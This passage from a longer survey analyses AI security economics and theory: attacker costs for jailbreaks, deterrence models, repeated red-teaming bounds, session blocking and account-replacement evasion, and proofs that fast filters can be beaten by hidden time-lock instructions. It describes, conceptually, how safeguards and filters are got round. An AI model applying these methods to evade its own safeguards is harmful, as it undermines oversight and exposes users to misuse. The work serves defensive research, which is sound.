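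A universal jailbreak is also reusable, so an attacker who spends $58 finding one and uses it on 1,000 requests pays about six cents per request for the search. The attacker can keep using it until the developer notices and fixes the problem.

### When an attack stops paying

The simplest test for deterrence compares the value of a success to the attacker with its average cost. *TRACE* (2026) calculates this cost as the average spending per target divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $0.50 and 2% of attempts succeed, each success costs $25 on average, which should deter attackers who would gain less than that. Halving the success rate or doubling the price of an attempt would double the average cost of a success.

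*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) applies this reasoning to x402, a payment system for software agents. Without defences, attackers got back 17 to 610 times what they spent, depending on which language model's output they targeted. The paper projects that with a combination of defences, they would get back less than they spent. None of 500 attacks succeeded in its tests, which puts the success rate below 0.6%.

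That isn't quite enough for the most profitable target. If undefended attacks nearly always succeed and the return is proportional to the success rate, a 0.6% success rate still returns 3.7 times the outlay. Showing that the return is less than the outlay requires showing that the success rate is below 1 in 610, which takes about 1,830 attacks without a success.

Comparing the attacker's costs with the defender's can be misleading. *Security Without Detection* (2025) reports that its defence for small internet-connected devices costs an attacker at least 100 times as much as the defender, and considers this enough to deter attackers who value the target at less than $10,000. But the attacker's total cost is at most $312, so an attacker who would gain $5,000 from a successful attack would profit on average if more than about 6% of attempts succeeded. The paper acknowledges that the defence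 can't deter state attackers with almost no marginal costs, or attacks that work on the first attempt.

#### A race to find the weakness

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), the defender also influences the payoff by committing to two rates. The discovery rate *m* is how fast they find and fix a weakness before anyone exploits it, and the repair rate μ is how fast they end a compromise once it has begun. The attacker sees both rates and chooses an effort *a*, at a cost of $c_A$ per unit. Each unit of effort adds *r* to the rate at which the attacker finds the weakness, and a working exploit earns *v* per unit of time.

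With exponentially distributed waiting times, the attacker wins the race with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*). A compromise then lasts 1/μ on average, so the attacker's expected profit is

$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m} \;-\; c_A a$$

The first bit of effort earns $vr/(m\mu)$ per unit, and each further unit earns less, because the attacker gets closer to winning for certain. If even the first bit earns no more than it costs, the best response is to make no effort at all. So the attacker is deterred when

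$$m\mu \;\ge\; \frac{vr}{c_A}$$

Below that threshold, the best response gives a compromise probability of

$$p = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{m\mu}{vr/c_A}}$$

Suppose $vr/c_A$ is 5, and the defender has a discovery rate of 1 and a repair rate of 2. The product of the two rates is 2, and the chance of a compromise is $1 - \sqrt{2/5}$, or about 37%. Raising the discovery rate to 2.5 brings the product to 5, and the attacker gives up.

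Better discovery doesn't always reduce the number of attacks at first. At the same repair rate, raising the discovery rate from 0.2 to 0.625 makes the attacker put in about 23% more effort to keep up, even though the chance of a compromise falls from 72% to 50%. A defender who only counts attempted attacks could conclude that the investment had failed.

Deterrence is much weaker than a worst-case guarantee. At a discovery rate of 2.5, an attacker who ignores the incentives and puts in the same effort as before still succeeds 19% of the time. The threshold also depends on *v*, which the defender has to guess. If the exploit is worth 20% more to the attacker than the defender thinks, the chance of compromise is 9% instead of zero, and if it is worth twice as much, the chance is 29%. When there are many possible attackers, the one with the highest $vr/c_A$ determines how much protection the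 defender needs.

The model also assumes that the attacker's gain grows with the length of the compromise. That fits someone who hijacks an AI system and keeps using it, but someone who wants a single dangerous answer or a stolen file gains everything at once. If a success is worth a fixed amount *V*, then by the same argument deterrence requires a discovery rate of at least $Vr/c_A$, however fast the defender makes repairs. In the example, where the gain grows over time, doubling the repair rate to 4 halves the discovery rate needed for deterrence, from 2.5 to 1.25. For an attacker who gains 2.5 immediately, with *r* and $c_A$ both equal to 1, the required rate stays at 2.5.

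### When accepting some attacks is cheaper

Deterrence can cost more than the attacks it prevents. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb weighed what an organisation spends on security against the losses it expects from breaches. Ebel and Mitra later added an attacker who responds to the defender's spending, and Majumdar and Chavan separated spending on discovery from spending on repair.

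Take the example again, with the repair rate fixed at 2. Suppose the defender loses 20 per unit of time during a compromise, so an average compromise costs 10, and each extra unit of discovery rate costs 2.5:

| Discovery rate | Spending on discovery | Chance of compromise | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 37% | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| 1.6 | 1.5 | 20% | 2 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 3.75 | 0% | 0 | 3.75 |

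The cheapest plan leaves a 20% chance of a compromise. Raising the discovery rate at first reduces the expected loss by more than it costs, but each further increase helps less, and past a rate of 1.6 the benefit no longer covers the cost. Full deterrence would be worth paying for if discovery cost 2 or less per unit. Above about 3.16 per unit, the defender should not buy any discovery.

In general, full deterrence is worthwhile if a unit of discovery costs at most $Lc_A/(2vr)$, where *L* is the defender's loss per unit of time. If the defender can also buy faster repair cheaply enough, deterrence may be worthwhile even when discovery costs more.

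This calculation counts only the defender's own losses. When someone misuses a language model, most of the harm may fall on people who have no say in the developer's budget. If the total harm in the example were 60 per unit of time instead of 20, deterrence would be worthwhile at any price up to 6, but a developer that counts only its own loss of 20 would still accept the 20% risk.

A defender who can't afford deterrence is sometimes better off spending on faster repair. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, the chance of a compromise is 58% whether the defender improves discovery alone or both discovery and repair. But the expected time under compromise is 0.58 with better discovery alone and 0.25 with both. When attacks are cheaper still, the best plan is to spend all the extra money on repair. Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to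 data on real attacks.

### Finding and fixing every attack

The race concerns a single weakness, but Majumdar and Chavan also ask whether a defender who keeps testing and repairing can eventually stop every attack in a set. Vassilev has argued that no fixed set of guardrails can stop all possible attacks on an AI system, but that result doesn't cover guardrails that keep changing.

Suppose there are *N* attacks. In each round of testing, every attack that still works has at least a probability ε of being discovered, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The defender fixes each discovered attack before the next round, and later updates never undo a fix. A given attack then survives *t* rounds with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and adding this up over all the attacks gives

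$$P(\text{any attack still works after } t \text{ rounds}) \;\le\; N(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

Running ln(*N*/δ)/ε rounds, rounded up, is enough to keep this probability at or below δ. With 1,000 attacks, a 1% chance of discovery per round and 95% confidence, that is 991 rounds. Majumdar and Chavan checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

If the chance of discovering each attack in a round stays at 1%, going from 1,000 attacks to a million raises the bound only from 991 rounds to 1,682. Cutting that chance to 0.01% for the original 1,000 attacks would raise it to about 99,000. But the chance of discovering each attack usually falls as the number of attacks grows. A 1% chance for each of 1,000 attacks means that testers find an average of ten in the first round. If they can find only one per round, at least one attack has a chance of 0.1% or less, and the bound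 rises to at least 9,904 rounds.

Defenders need far fewer rounds when each repair covers many attacks. Suppose each round tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random. If the defender fixes only that attack, fixing them all takes 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks form 100 families of ten and each repair covers a whole family, the average is 519. Such repairs still help if some of them fail. If half fail without undoing earlier ones, the average doubles, because each family's chance of being fixed in a given round is half as large.

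#### When the set of attacks grows

The theorem applies only if the set of attacks is finite. Any limit on prompt length makes it finite, but the set is still far too large to test one attack at a time, so the defender depends on repairs that each block an enormous family of attacks.

The set of possible attacks also grows. Longer context windows let attackers fill a prompt with many more examples of the behaviour they want, and new tools give them new ways to misuse a model. Majumdar and Chavan show that each attack still gets fixed eventually if it has a steady chance of being discovered once it becomes available, though there may never be a time when all attacks are fixed.

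For example, suppose one new attack becomes possible in each round, and each open attack has a 1% chance per round of being found and fixed. Any given attack has a 95% chance of being fixed within 299 rounds. But in the long run about 100 attacks are open at any moment, because at that number the defender fixes about one per round, as fast as new ones appear. Doubling the chance of discovery would halve the number of open attacks to 50, which helps but doesn't guarantee robustness, since an attacker needs only one.

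#### Attacks that testers rarely find

An attack that the testers' methods can't find stays open however many rounds they run. An attack they can find may also stay open if the chance of discovery falls too quickly. If the chance in round *t* is 1/(*t* + 1), the attack survives *n* rounds with probability 1/(*n* + 1), so the defender eventually finds it. If the chance is $1/(t+1)^2$, the defender has a 50% chance of never finding it. Eventual discovery is certain when the chances sum to infinity, as they do in the first case but not the second. A company that keeps cutting its testing may therefore leave an attack open forever.

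Users and attackers can also reveal weaknesses that testers miss. An incident report counts as a discovery in the theorem, but by then someone has already been harmed. The theorem bounds how long attacks keep working, but not the damage they do in the meantime.

#### Repairs that don't last

Further training can undo fixes to a language model because it changes the whole model. Qi and colleagues found that later fine-tuning can disrupt safety training. Even a small rate of failure breaks the guarantee. If, in each round, each fix has a 0.1% chance of being undone and each open attack has a 1% chance of being found and fixed, then about 9% of attacks will be open in the long run.

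A repair in one area may also do little for others. The *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the ten universal biology jailbreaks in the expert's set stopped working between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The number of working jailbreaks in the four other domains stayed about the same or rose.

Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping every confirmed attack in a growing test set and rerunning it after each update, together with harmless prompts so that a filter can't pass by blocking everything. If the model's answers vary randomly, a single failed retry of an attack proves little. It takes 299 failed tries in a row to show with 95% confidence that an attack now succeeds less than 1% of the time, so checking 1,000 old attacks takes 299,000 tries per update. Even then, the test covers only the exact attacks in the set, not their variations.

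### Blocking the user instead of the prompt

A defender can also use the attacker's failed attempts. Most people who break a safeguard need several tries, and a filter may catch some of those tries. If the system blocks the user after a few suspicious prompts, the attacker can't keep looking for a prompt that works.

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) tested this with data from an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. They collected about 280,000 prompts from some 15,000 players, who faced different language models and defences. In the open-ended version of the game with GPT-4, successful players needed an average of 14 to 34 prompts to get past each single defence after the easiest levels.

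To test session blocking, Pfister and colleagues took successful sessions whose final prompt got past every defence. They replayed the earlier prompts in those sessions and counted how many the defences flagged. Ending a session after three flags from the combined defence would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

The players didn't know about this rule and faced no penalty for a failed prompt. Someone who knew that the third flag would end the session would probably be more careful, or test ideas on another model first. The 75% therefore measures how well the rule works against people who aren't trying to avoid it.

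Blocking also affects honest users. With GPT-4, the combined defence flagged 1.9% of ordinary prompts, but 26% of harmless prompts that Pfister and colleagues wrote to look suspicious, such as questions about codes and passwords. If flags are independent, a user who sends ten ordinary prompts has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching three flags. The chance rises to about 30% for a hundred ordinary prompts and 51% for ten suspicious-looking ones. A service with long sessions would therefore need to let old flags expire, which also gives patient attackers more tries.

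#### What new accounts do to the limit

A blocked attacker can return with a new account. Pfister and colleagues counted only each player's first session at a given level, so their result doesn't show how well the rule works against people who return. If each new account had an independent 25% chance of success, an attacker with ten accounts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers could do better, because they can use what they learned from the blocked accounts.

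The limit then puts a price on flags. An attacker who triggers 30 flags before finding an attack that works loses ten accounts and succeeds with the eleventh. Many services ask for a phone number to make new accounts harder to open, but The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that throwaway numbers for verification typically cost less than 30 cents. At that price, eleven accounts would cost at most $3.30, or about ten cents per flag, and the total would grow linearly with the number of flags.

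Stricter rules can raise that price. University of Cambridge researchers who track this market report that verification is expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards are expensive and the rules require photo identification. In the United States and Britain, verification costs almost as little as in Russia.

Large organisations can replace accounts on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude for training their own models. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the data-collection requests with requests from other customers.

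These companies were copying the model's abilities, not necessarily trying to jailbreak it, but their accounts would get around a per-user limit in the same way. Anthropic responded by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and large numbers of similar prompts. Linking accounts lets a defender count flags for the whole group, so buying another account no longer resets the count. Linking works less well when attackers share accounts with other customers, because blocking the group then blocks those customers too.

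In Majumdar and Chavan's model, blocking accounts raises the attacker's cost of effort, $c_A$. Doubling that cost in the earlier example would cut the chance of a compromise from 37% to 11%. But new accounts add only $3.30 to a search that already costs $58, an increase of less than 6%, which lowers the chance only to 35%.

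## Limits on computing power

The minimax theorem puts no limit on either side's computation. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025, revised October 2026), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss limit each side's computation and ask what it can still guarantee. The attacker may send any input, not just a slightly altered ordinary one. Both sides are circuits, and a circuit's size is its number of logic gates, which is roughly the time it takes to run. Both can also draw examples of ordinary inputs with correct answers.

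### Beating every opponent of a given size

The defender answers each input and may also flag it as suspicious. The relevant measure is the flag gap, the difference between how often the defender flags the attacker's inputs and how often it flags ordinary ones. Flagging everything doesn't help, because it makes the gap zero.

A transferable attack is a single procedure of a given size that beats every defender up to some other size without seeing their models. The attack must make all these defenders get a large share of the answers wrong, without giving any of them a noticeable flag gap. Either requirement alone is easy to meet, since an attacker can cause errors by sending strange questions too hard for any small defender, or avoid suspicion by sending ordinary inputs.

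A published defence trains a model, publishes it with a rule for flagging, and keeps secret only the random numbers and data that the rule uses. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs. For every attacker up to a given size who can study the model before attacking, either the model's answers must be mostly right or the flag gap must be noticeable.

An active defence also publishes a model and a rule, but it can do further computation after the input arrives and return that result instead of the published model's answer.

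Encryption gives a simple example of a transferable attack. Suppose every ordinary input contains a visible bit and an encrypted copy of it, and the right answer is the encrypted bit. A model can answer perfectly by copying the visible bit. The attacker chooses the two bits independently, which takes only the public key. Copying is then right half the time, and a defender who can't break the encryption can't do better, or even tell that the inputs have changed. Gluch and colleagues show how to add this weakness to any classification task, so attacks of this kind exist if secure public-key encryption does. The modified tasks are artificial, and the construction doesn't show that an ordinary task such as spam filtering has the same weakness.

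Other tasks have a published defence that withstands attackers with any amount of computing power. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 999, all equally common, and the right answer is "low" below some unknown threshold and "high" from there upwards. If the defender has seen that 412 is low and 420 is high, only the seven numbers in between are in doubt, and it flags those. Ordinary inputs fall there 0.7% of the time. An attacker who wants errors on 10% of inputs must send these numbers at least 10% of the time, however much computation it uses, so the flag rate rises by at least 9.3 percentage points.

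A published defence may not exist even when there is no transferable attack. Without a transferable attack, every attack fails against some defender, but it may be a different defender for each attack. A published defence has to withstand all the attacks by itself. With the two spam filters F and G from earlier, each edit fails against one of the filters, but neither filter stops both edits.

### Attack or defence at a quadratic gap

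For classification, where each input has exactly one right answer, Gluch and colleagues prove that a large enough difference in size closes this gap. Take any two-label task that circuits somewhat smaller than √*S* can learn. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, at least one of these exists:

- a transferable attack of size *S* against all defenders smaller than √*S*
- a published defence of size *S* against all attackers smaller than √*S*.

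The proof sets up a zero-sum game with one row for every small attacker and one column for every small defender. There are finitely many circuits of a given size, so the table is finite, though enormous. Suppose the attacker wants an error rate of at least 10% and a flag gap below one percentage point. The defender's payoff is then

$$\frac{P(\text{right answer})}{0.9} + \frac{\text{flag gap}}{0.01}$$

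The game includes two versions of each defender. One is rewarded for flagging attacks more often than ordinary inputs and the other for flagging them less often, so a gap in either direction counts. The minimax theorem implies that the game has a value and that each side has a best mixed strategy.

That strategy might mix so many circuits that no attacker or defender of size *S* could contain them all. Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that a small mixture does almost as well. Draw *k* attackers at random from the best mixture and use each equally often. Against one particular defender, the chance that this sample does worse than the full mixture by more than a share γ of the payoff range is at most $e^{-2k\gamma^2}$. With *N* possible defenders, the chance that the sample does this badly against any of them is at most *N* times as large. If that is below 1, some sample must work against them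 all, so it is enough that

$$k > \frac{\ln N}{2\gamma^2}$$

For γ = 0.05, this takes about 2,760 attackers against a million defenders and 5,530 against a trillion. The number of circuits of size *m* grows roughly like *m* raised to a multiple of *m*, so its logarithm grows roughly like *m* log *m*. A mixture of about *m* log *m* circuits, each of size *m*, has a total size of about *m*² log *m*, which explains the quadratic gap.

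If the value of the game is below 1, the attacker's small mixture keeps the payoff below 1 against every small defender. Neither term of the payoff can then reach 1, so every small defender gets more than 10% of answers wrong and has a flag gap below one point, which makes the mixture a transferable attack.

If the value is at least 1, the defender has a small mixture that does well against every small attacker, either by flagging the attacker's inputs at an unusual rate or by answering them mostly correctly. To turn this into a published defence, the defender trains an accurate model in the ordinary way, publishes it, and secretly tosses a coin to choose one of two flagging rules:

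- Flag whatever the mixture would flag.
- Flag inputs on which the mixture and the published model disagree.

If the mixture can detect an attacker, there is a flag gap under the first rule. Against any other attacker, the mixture's answers are mostly right, so a published model that is often wrong will often disagree with it. The two disagree much less on ordinary inputs, and this difference creates a flag gap under the second rule.

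Unlike real attackers, the attackers in the table haven't seen the published model, so the proof has them train their own copy first. An attacker's size then includes the computation needed for training, which is why small circuits must be able to learn the task.

An earlier paper, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch, Turan and colleagues, 2024), proved that every classification task has a transferable attack, a published defence or a watermark that lets a model's owner prove the model is theirs. Gluch and colleagues show that such a watermark also yields a transferable attack, so the earlier proof already implied that every task has an attack or a defence, but with weak guarantees. For attacks that cause 10% errors, it allowed a flag gap of up to 80 points, while the new proof allows only one point.

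The new guarantees are still weak for a defender. At the same settings, the published defence is guaranteed to have either an error rate below 25% or a flag gap of at least 0.005 percentage points. If the rule flags 10% of ordinary inputs, the defender would need about 140 million inputs from the attacker before a gap that small exceeded twice its standard error. The constant factors are also very large, because the payoffs span about 200 points and the proof tolerates an error of only 0.005. This makes γ about 0.000025, so the mixture needs about 800 million times ln *N* circuits.

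Even without those factors, the quadratic gap severely limits the guarantee. If a developer spends 10²⁶ operations on a defence, the guarantee would cover only attacks that use up to the square root of that, 10¹³ operations (10 TFLOPs). Even the least compute-intensive attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues ran on models with at least four billion parameters needed more than twice that per request to succeed half the time, so the guarantee would not cover them.

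The transferable attack only rules out defenders with much less computation than the attacker, and large developers usually have far more computation than the people attacking their models. Gluch and colleagues call the dichotomy good news either way, because there is no point in trying harder if there is no defence, but the theorem is no reason for large developers to stop trying.

### Questions with many right answers

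The second flagging rule works because two different answers to a classification question can't both be right. Most requests to a language model have many good answers, so two models can disagree without either being wrong. Gluch and colleagues construct a task of this kind, which they call generative, where the dichotomy fails just below a quadratic gap.

The task uses a long computation in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, so extra processors barely speed it up. A question gives the state of the computation after ℓ steps, with a short proof that the state is genuine. A right answer is any genuine state at least √ℓ steps later, again with a proof. Most ordinary questions come from the first few steps, and half of them are encrypted, which hides how far along they are.

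A defender can run the computation for a long time during training and publish a model that stores some of the states. The model then answers nearly all ordinary questions. But each answer is also a valid question, so the attacker can keep feeding the model's answers back to it. Starting from step 1, this reaches step one million in about 2,000 rounds. The model must fail eventually, since neither training nor the attack was long enough to run the computation further.

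The attacker encrypts the question on which the model failed and sends it half the time, sending ordinary unencrypted questions the rest of the time. The flagging rule can't distinguish this mixture from ordinary traffic. The model fails on at least about half of the encrypted questions, so it gets at least about a quarter of all the answers wrong.

An active defence continues from the state in the question. At step one million, it has to run only 1,000 more steps. If the question is encrypted, the defence uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it.

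With a training budget of about *S* and roughly √*S* of further computation per question, this defence withstands attackers of size *S*. No published defence with the same training budget does, even against attackers whose size is only about √*S* times the cost of running the published model. (The exact exponent is slightly above one half and depends on how well the computation resists parallel processing.)

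This task therefore has neither a transferable attack nor a published defence at these sizes. The active defence's final computation works without the published model, so it is a small defender that no attacker of size *S* can beat.

The separation holds only if the published model uses much less than √*S* computation per run. Otherwise the defender could publish the active procedure as its model. A language model that reasons before answering is also a fixed program that its developer could publish, so its advantage comes from using more computation per question, not from keeping the method secret.

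The proof also needs several cryptographic assumptions:

- computations that parallel processing can't speed up much, even on average inputs
- proofs of a long computation that a party can cheaply extend by one step at a time
- identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, in which any name can serve as a public key.

The identity-based part gives the attacker keys to some encrypted questions so that the attacker can check the model's answers to them. Without these keys, the defender might hide a stronger model that works only on encrypted questions. Another version of the theorem, which concerns data, replaces the long computation with digital signatures and short proofs of knowing a certain number of signatures. In that version, the active defence trains on *K* examples and draws about √*K* more after it sees the question.

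Classification tasks don't allow a separation like this. The defender can put the extra computation into the published flagging rule and flag any input on which the computation's result differs from the model's answer. This turns an active defence into a published one of about the same total size, with a somewhat weaker guarantee. It remains open whether every learnable generative task has an attack or a defence at a quadratic or larger gap, and whether some classification task has neither at a smaller gap.

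### Models that reason for longer

Gluch and colleagues present the separation as formal evidence for an effect that OpenAI had reported in January 2025. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks. They varied how long the models reasoned and, in many tests, the attacker's effort, measured by prompt length, number of attempts or optimisation steps.

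In one set of tests, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage written by the attacker. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. Longer attack prompts succeeded more often, but for any fixed length, the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. A little extra reasoning sometimes helped the attacker, probably because the model could then follow the instruction to multiply by seven.

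The researchers also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them the level. The testers collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each prompt at the other four:

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
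| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level of reasoning roughly doubled the average number of attempts per success, from 11.0 to 22.6, which is far from reducing the success rate to zero. With 20 successes per level, that difference is only about twice its standard error if attempts are independent.

More reasoning by the target model did little to stop an attacking model that could rewrite harmful requests and had up to 25 tries. The attacker usually removed the obvious bad intent and asked for related information that the target model's policy arguably allowed. Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the policy and the grader. Someone relying on the safeguard has little reason to care whether harmful information gets out because the model is weak or because its policy has a loophole.

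The theorem doesn't explain the clearest of these gains, which were on arithmetic problems. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, so it counts as classification, where a published defence of similar total size can do nearly as well. The rewritten requests have many acceptable answers, as in the theorem, but the benefit mostly disappeared on them. The theorem also assumes that the attacker moves only once, before any active answers appear, whereas the human testers could learn from each reply.

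In the theorem, the defender decides how much computation to do, but Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made attacks more successful. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a typical amount. The researchers suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might cause deliberately.

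#### When attackers can read the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They held the reasoning to a set length, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by cutting it off or adding the word "Wait" to make it continue. At the longest setting, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of prompt injections, up from 35%, and resisted about 80% of attempts to extract a secret from its instructions, up from 60%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

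The results reversed when the researchers looked for failures in the reasoning itself. By this measure, the resistance of one 14-billion-parameter model to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew. If each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, the chance that *L* tokens reveal something is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

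With *p* = 0.0001, that is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The harm from an attack that affects only the model's reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. If a password appears in the reasoning, it has leaked even if the final answer omits it. The theorem does not protect against such leaks because it covers only errors in the final answer. A prompt injection usually has to change what the model finally does, so Wu and colleagues consider its appearance in the reasoning less worrying.

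Hiding the reasoning helps only partly. In a competition that Wu and colleagues cite, people extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models that use tools while reasoning can also cause harm before they give an answer. In a simulated test, one model's resistance to unsafe tool calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

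#### When training has to come first

Extra reasoning helped much less against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that in OpenAI's tests it lowered the success rate of one set of image attacks only from 46% to 39%. Their explanation is that a model has to understand an attacked input well enough to follow instructions about it, and that it learns to do so from similar training data.

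To test this, they compared three related models with different amounts of training on attacked images. Each image contained an insulting sentence, and the attacker altered the pixels to make the model repeat it. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore any text in the image. The table shows the attacker's loss after 300 steps, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the sentence:

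| Earlier training on attacked images | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model that was already robust. The experiment had just two runs per setting and varied the instruction, not the length of reasoning. In a more direct test of longer reasoning, McDonald and colleagues gave a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model more time and saw little benefit until they had trained its image-processing part on attacks.

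The theorem doesn't involve this dependence on training, because its active defence never uses the trained model. Gluch and colleagues acknowledge that they study a separate computation, not a model computing for longer, and leave open whether some task forces the defender to reuse what it learned in training. The theorem therefore proves that computing after the input arrives can help on a specially built task, but not how much it will help a particular language model. Gluch and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues, who attacked a range of defences that do extra computation on each input. None did better than fixed defences, and all took more computation to run.

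### When both sides spend more

A test with a fixed attack can't show which side gains if both attacker and defender get more computation. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* to tests that use a few model sizes and a fixed amount of computation, since many attacks improve with more of it. They ask how the two sides' gains trade off when the defender also uses more computation, for example on adversarial training. Size alone seems to be a poor defence. Zaremba and colleagues cite the paper's finding that larger models not specifically trained against attacks tend to be only modestly more robust, and not reliably so.

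Such experiments could measure something close to the quantity in the theorem. Suppose that whenever the defender doubles its computation, the attacker needs four times as much to keep the same success rate. The attacker's computation then grows with the square of the defender's, and growth on both sides favours the defender. If the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much, its computation grows with the square root of the defender's, and growth on both sides favours the attacker. Zaremba and colleagues vary the effort on both sides, but they measure the attacker's in prompt length, attempts or optimisation steps, and the defender's in computation. Estimating the exponent would require measuring both in the same unit.

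## Guarantees that need no attack budget

Most of the guarantees so far hold only up to some number of tokens, training examples or queries. But anyone who writes to a chatbot can send any text that fits in the input, and so can a stranger who emails the owner of an AI assistant. A defender could guarantee safety by refusing every input, so a useful guarantee must also let ordinary requests work. Several theorems rule out ways of separating safe text from unsafe text, but each depends on premises that a defender may be able to avoid. Other guarantees allow any text and limit something else, such as what the model can do after an attack succeeds.

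### Rewriting unsafe prompts

A wrapper edits a prompt before the model sees it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, ask whether a wrapper can have three properties at once:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It is complete, so every prompt is safe after rewriting.

They prove that this is impossible if the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

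Suppose each prompt is a point on a line from 0 to 1 that gives its harm score, and a prompt is safe if its score is below 0.5. The wrapper leaves the prompts at 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. By continuity, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, which isn't safe.

The general proof works the same way. The prompts that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged form a closed set, so the set contains the limit of any sequence of its points. This set includes every safe prompt. The safe region is open, and in a connected space only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The safe region is neither of these, so it isn't closed, and the wrapper must leave at least one prompt on the region's edge unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof with Lean.

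The prompt that gets through has a score exactly at the threshold, so it may be harmless in practice. If a score of exactly 0.5 counted as safe, a wrapper that lowers every score above 0.5 to 0.5 would have all three properties in this example.

A stronger theorem identifies prompts that stay above the threshold after the wrapper edits them. It applies only if the wrapper's edits lower the score, per unit of distance, less than half as fast as the score rises at the edge of the safe region. To test it, Bhatt and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid of prompts that varied in how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority. They then built a wrapper that moved prompts in directions where the score hardly changed. The theorem predicted that 3 particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. A discontinuous wrapper that could move each prompt up to eight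 grid steps left no cell above the threshold.

The space of real prompts isn't connected, because nothing lies halfway between two prompts. Bhatt and colleagues respond that any finite set of measured scores extends to a continuous function on a connected space, where the theorem applies. But the point on the edge may not correspond to any prompt that anyone could type.

They also prove that, on a finite set of prompts, a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must sometimes give two prompts the same rewrite, because it turns an unsafe prompt into a safe one and leaves that safe one as it is. This is hardly a drawback, since a filter that replaces every harmful prompt with the same harmless one does so on purpose, and the operator can log the original first. Filters that simply block prompts are discontinuous, so the main theorem doesn't cover them.

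### Filters weaker than the model

The wrapper theorem places no limit on the defender's computation. Real filters are usually much smaller than the model they protect, because running a second large model on every prompt is expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference alone can make filtering impossible.

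Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which let someone lock a message quickly but take a set number of steps to open. As with the long computation in Gluch and colleagues' proof, extra processors don't speed up the opening. The attacker hides a locked request in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has time to open it, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't detect it. If the filter passes 99% of ordinary prompts, it therefore passes about 99% of these. Unlike the transferable attacks in the previous section, this attack takes little computation from the attacker, because the model does the slow step of opening the puzzle.

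The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which follows from standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography. It also assumes that ordinary prompts vary enough to hide a message in. The most restrictive assumption is that the model solves the puzzle and follows the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues construct a model that does this, which they acknowledge is contrived. They therefore prove that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but a fast filter might still protect a particular one.

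The theorem also doesn't apply to defenders who can inspect the model's internals, or to those whose filter can use as much computation as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still need the untrusted model, and how they would make the filter trustworthy. One possible answer is that judging a request is a narrower task than answering it, so a developer may be able to test the filter more thoroughly than the model.

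Ball and colleagues prove that a filter that rewords prompts to destroy the hidden message can also fail, if there is a watermark that survives the kinds of edits the filter makes. They note that fully provable watermarks of this kind don't exist yet.

Two further theorems cover filters that use far more computation, including any that run in polynomial time. They require either a secret key shared by the model and the attacker or a published key for the model that the attacker can use. That could happen if someone planted a backdoor in the model, but it isn't a weakness of models in general.

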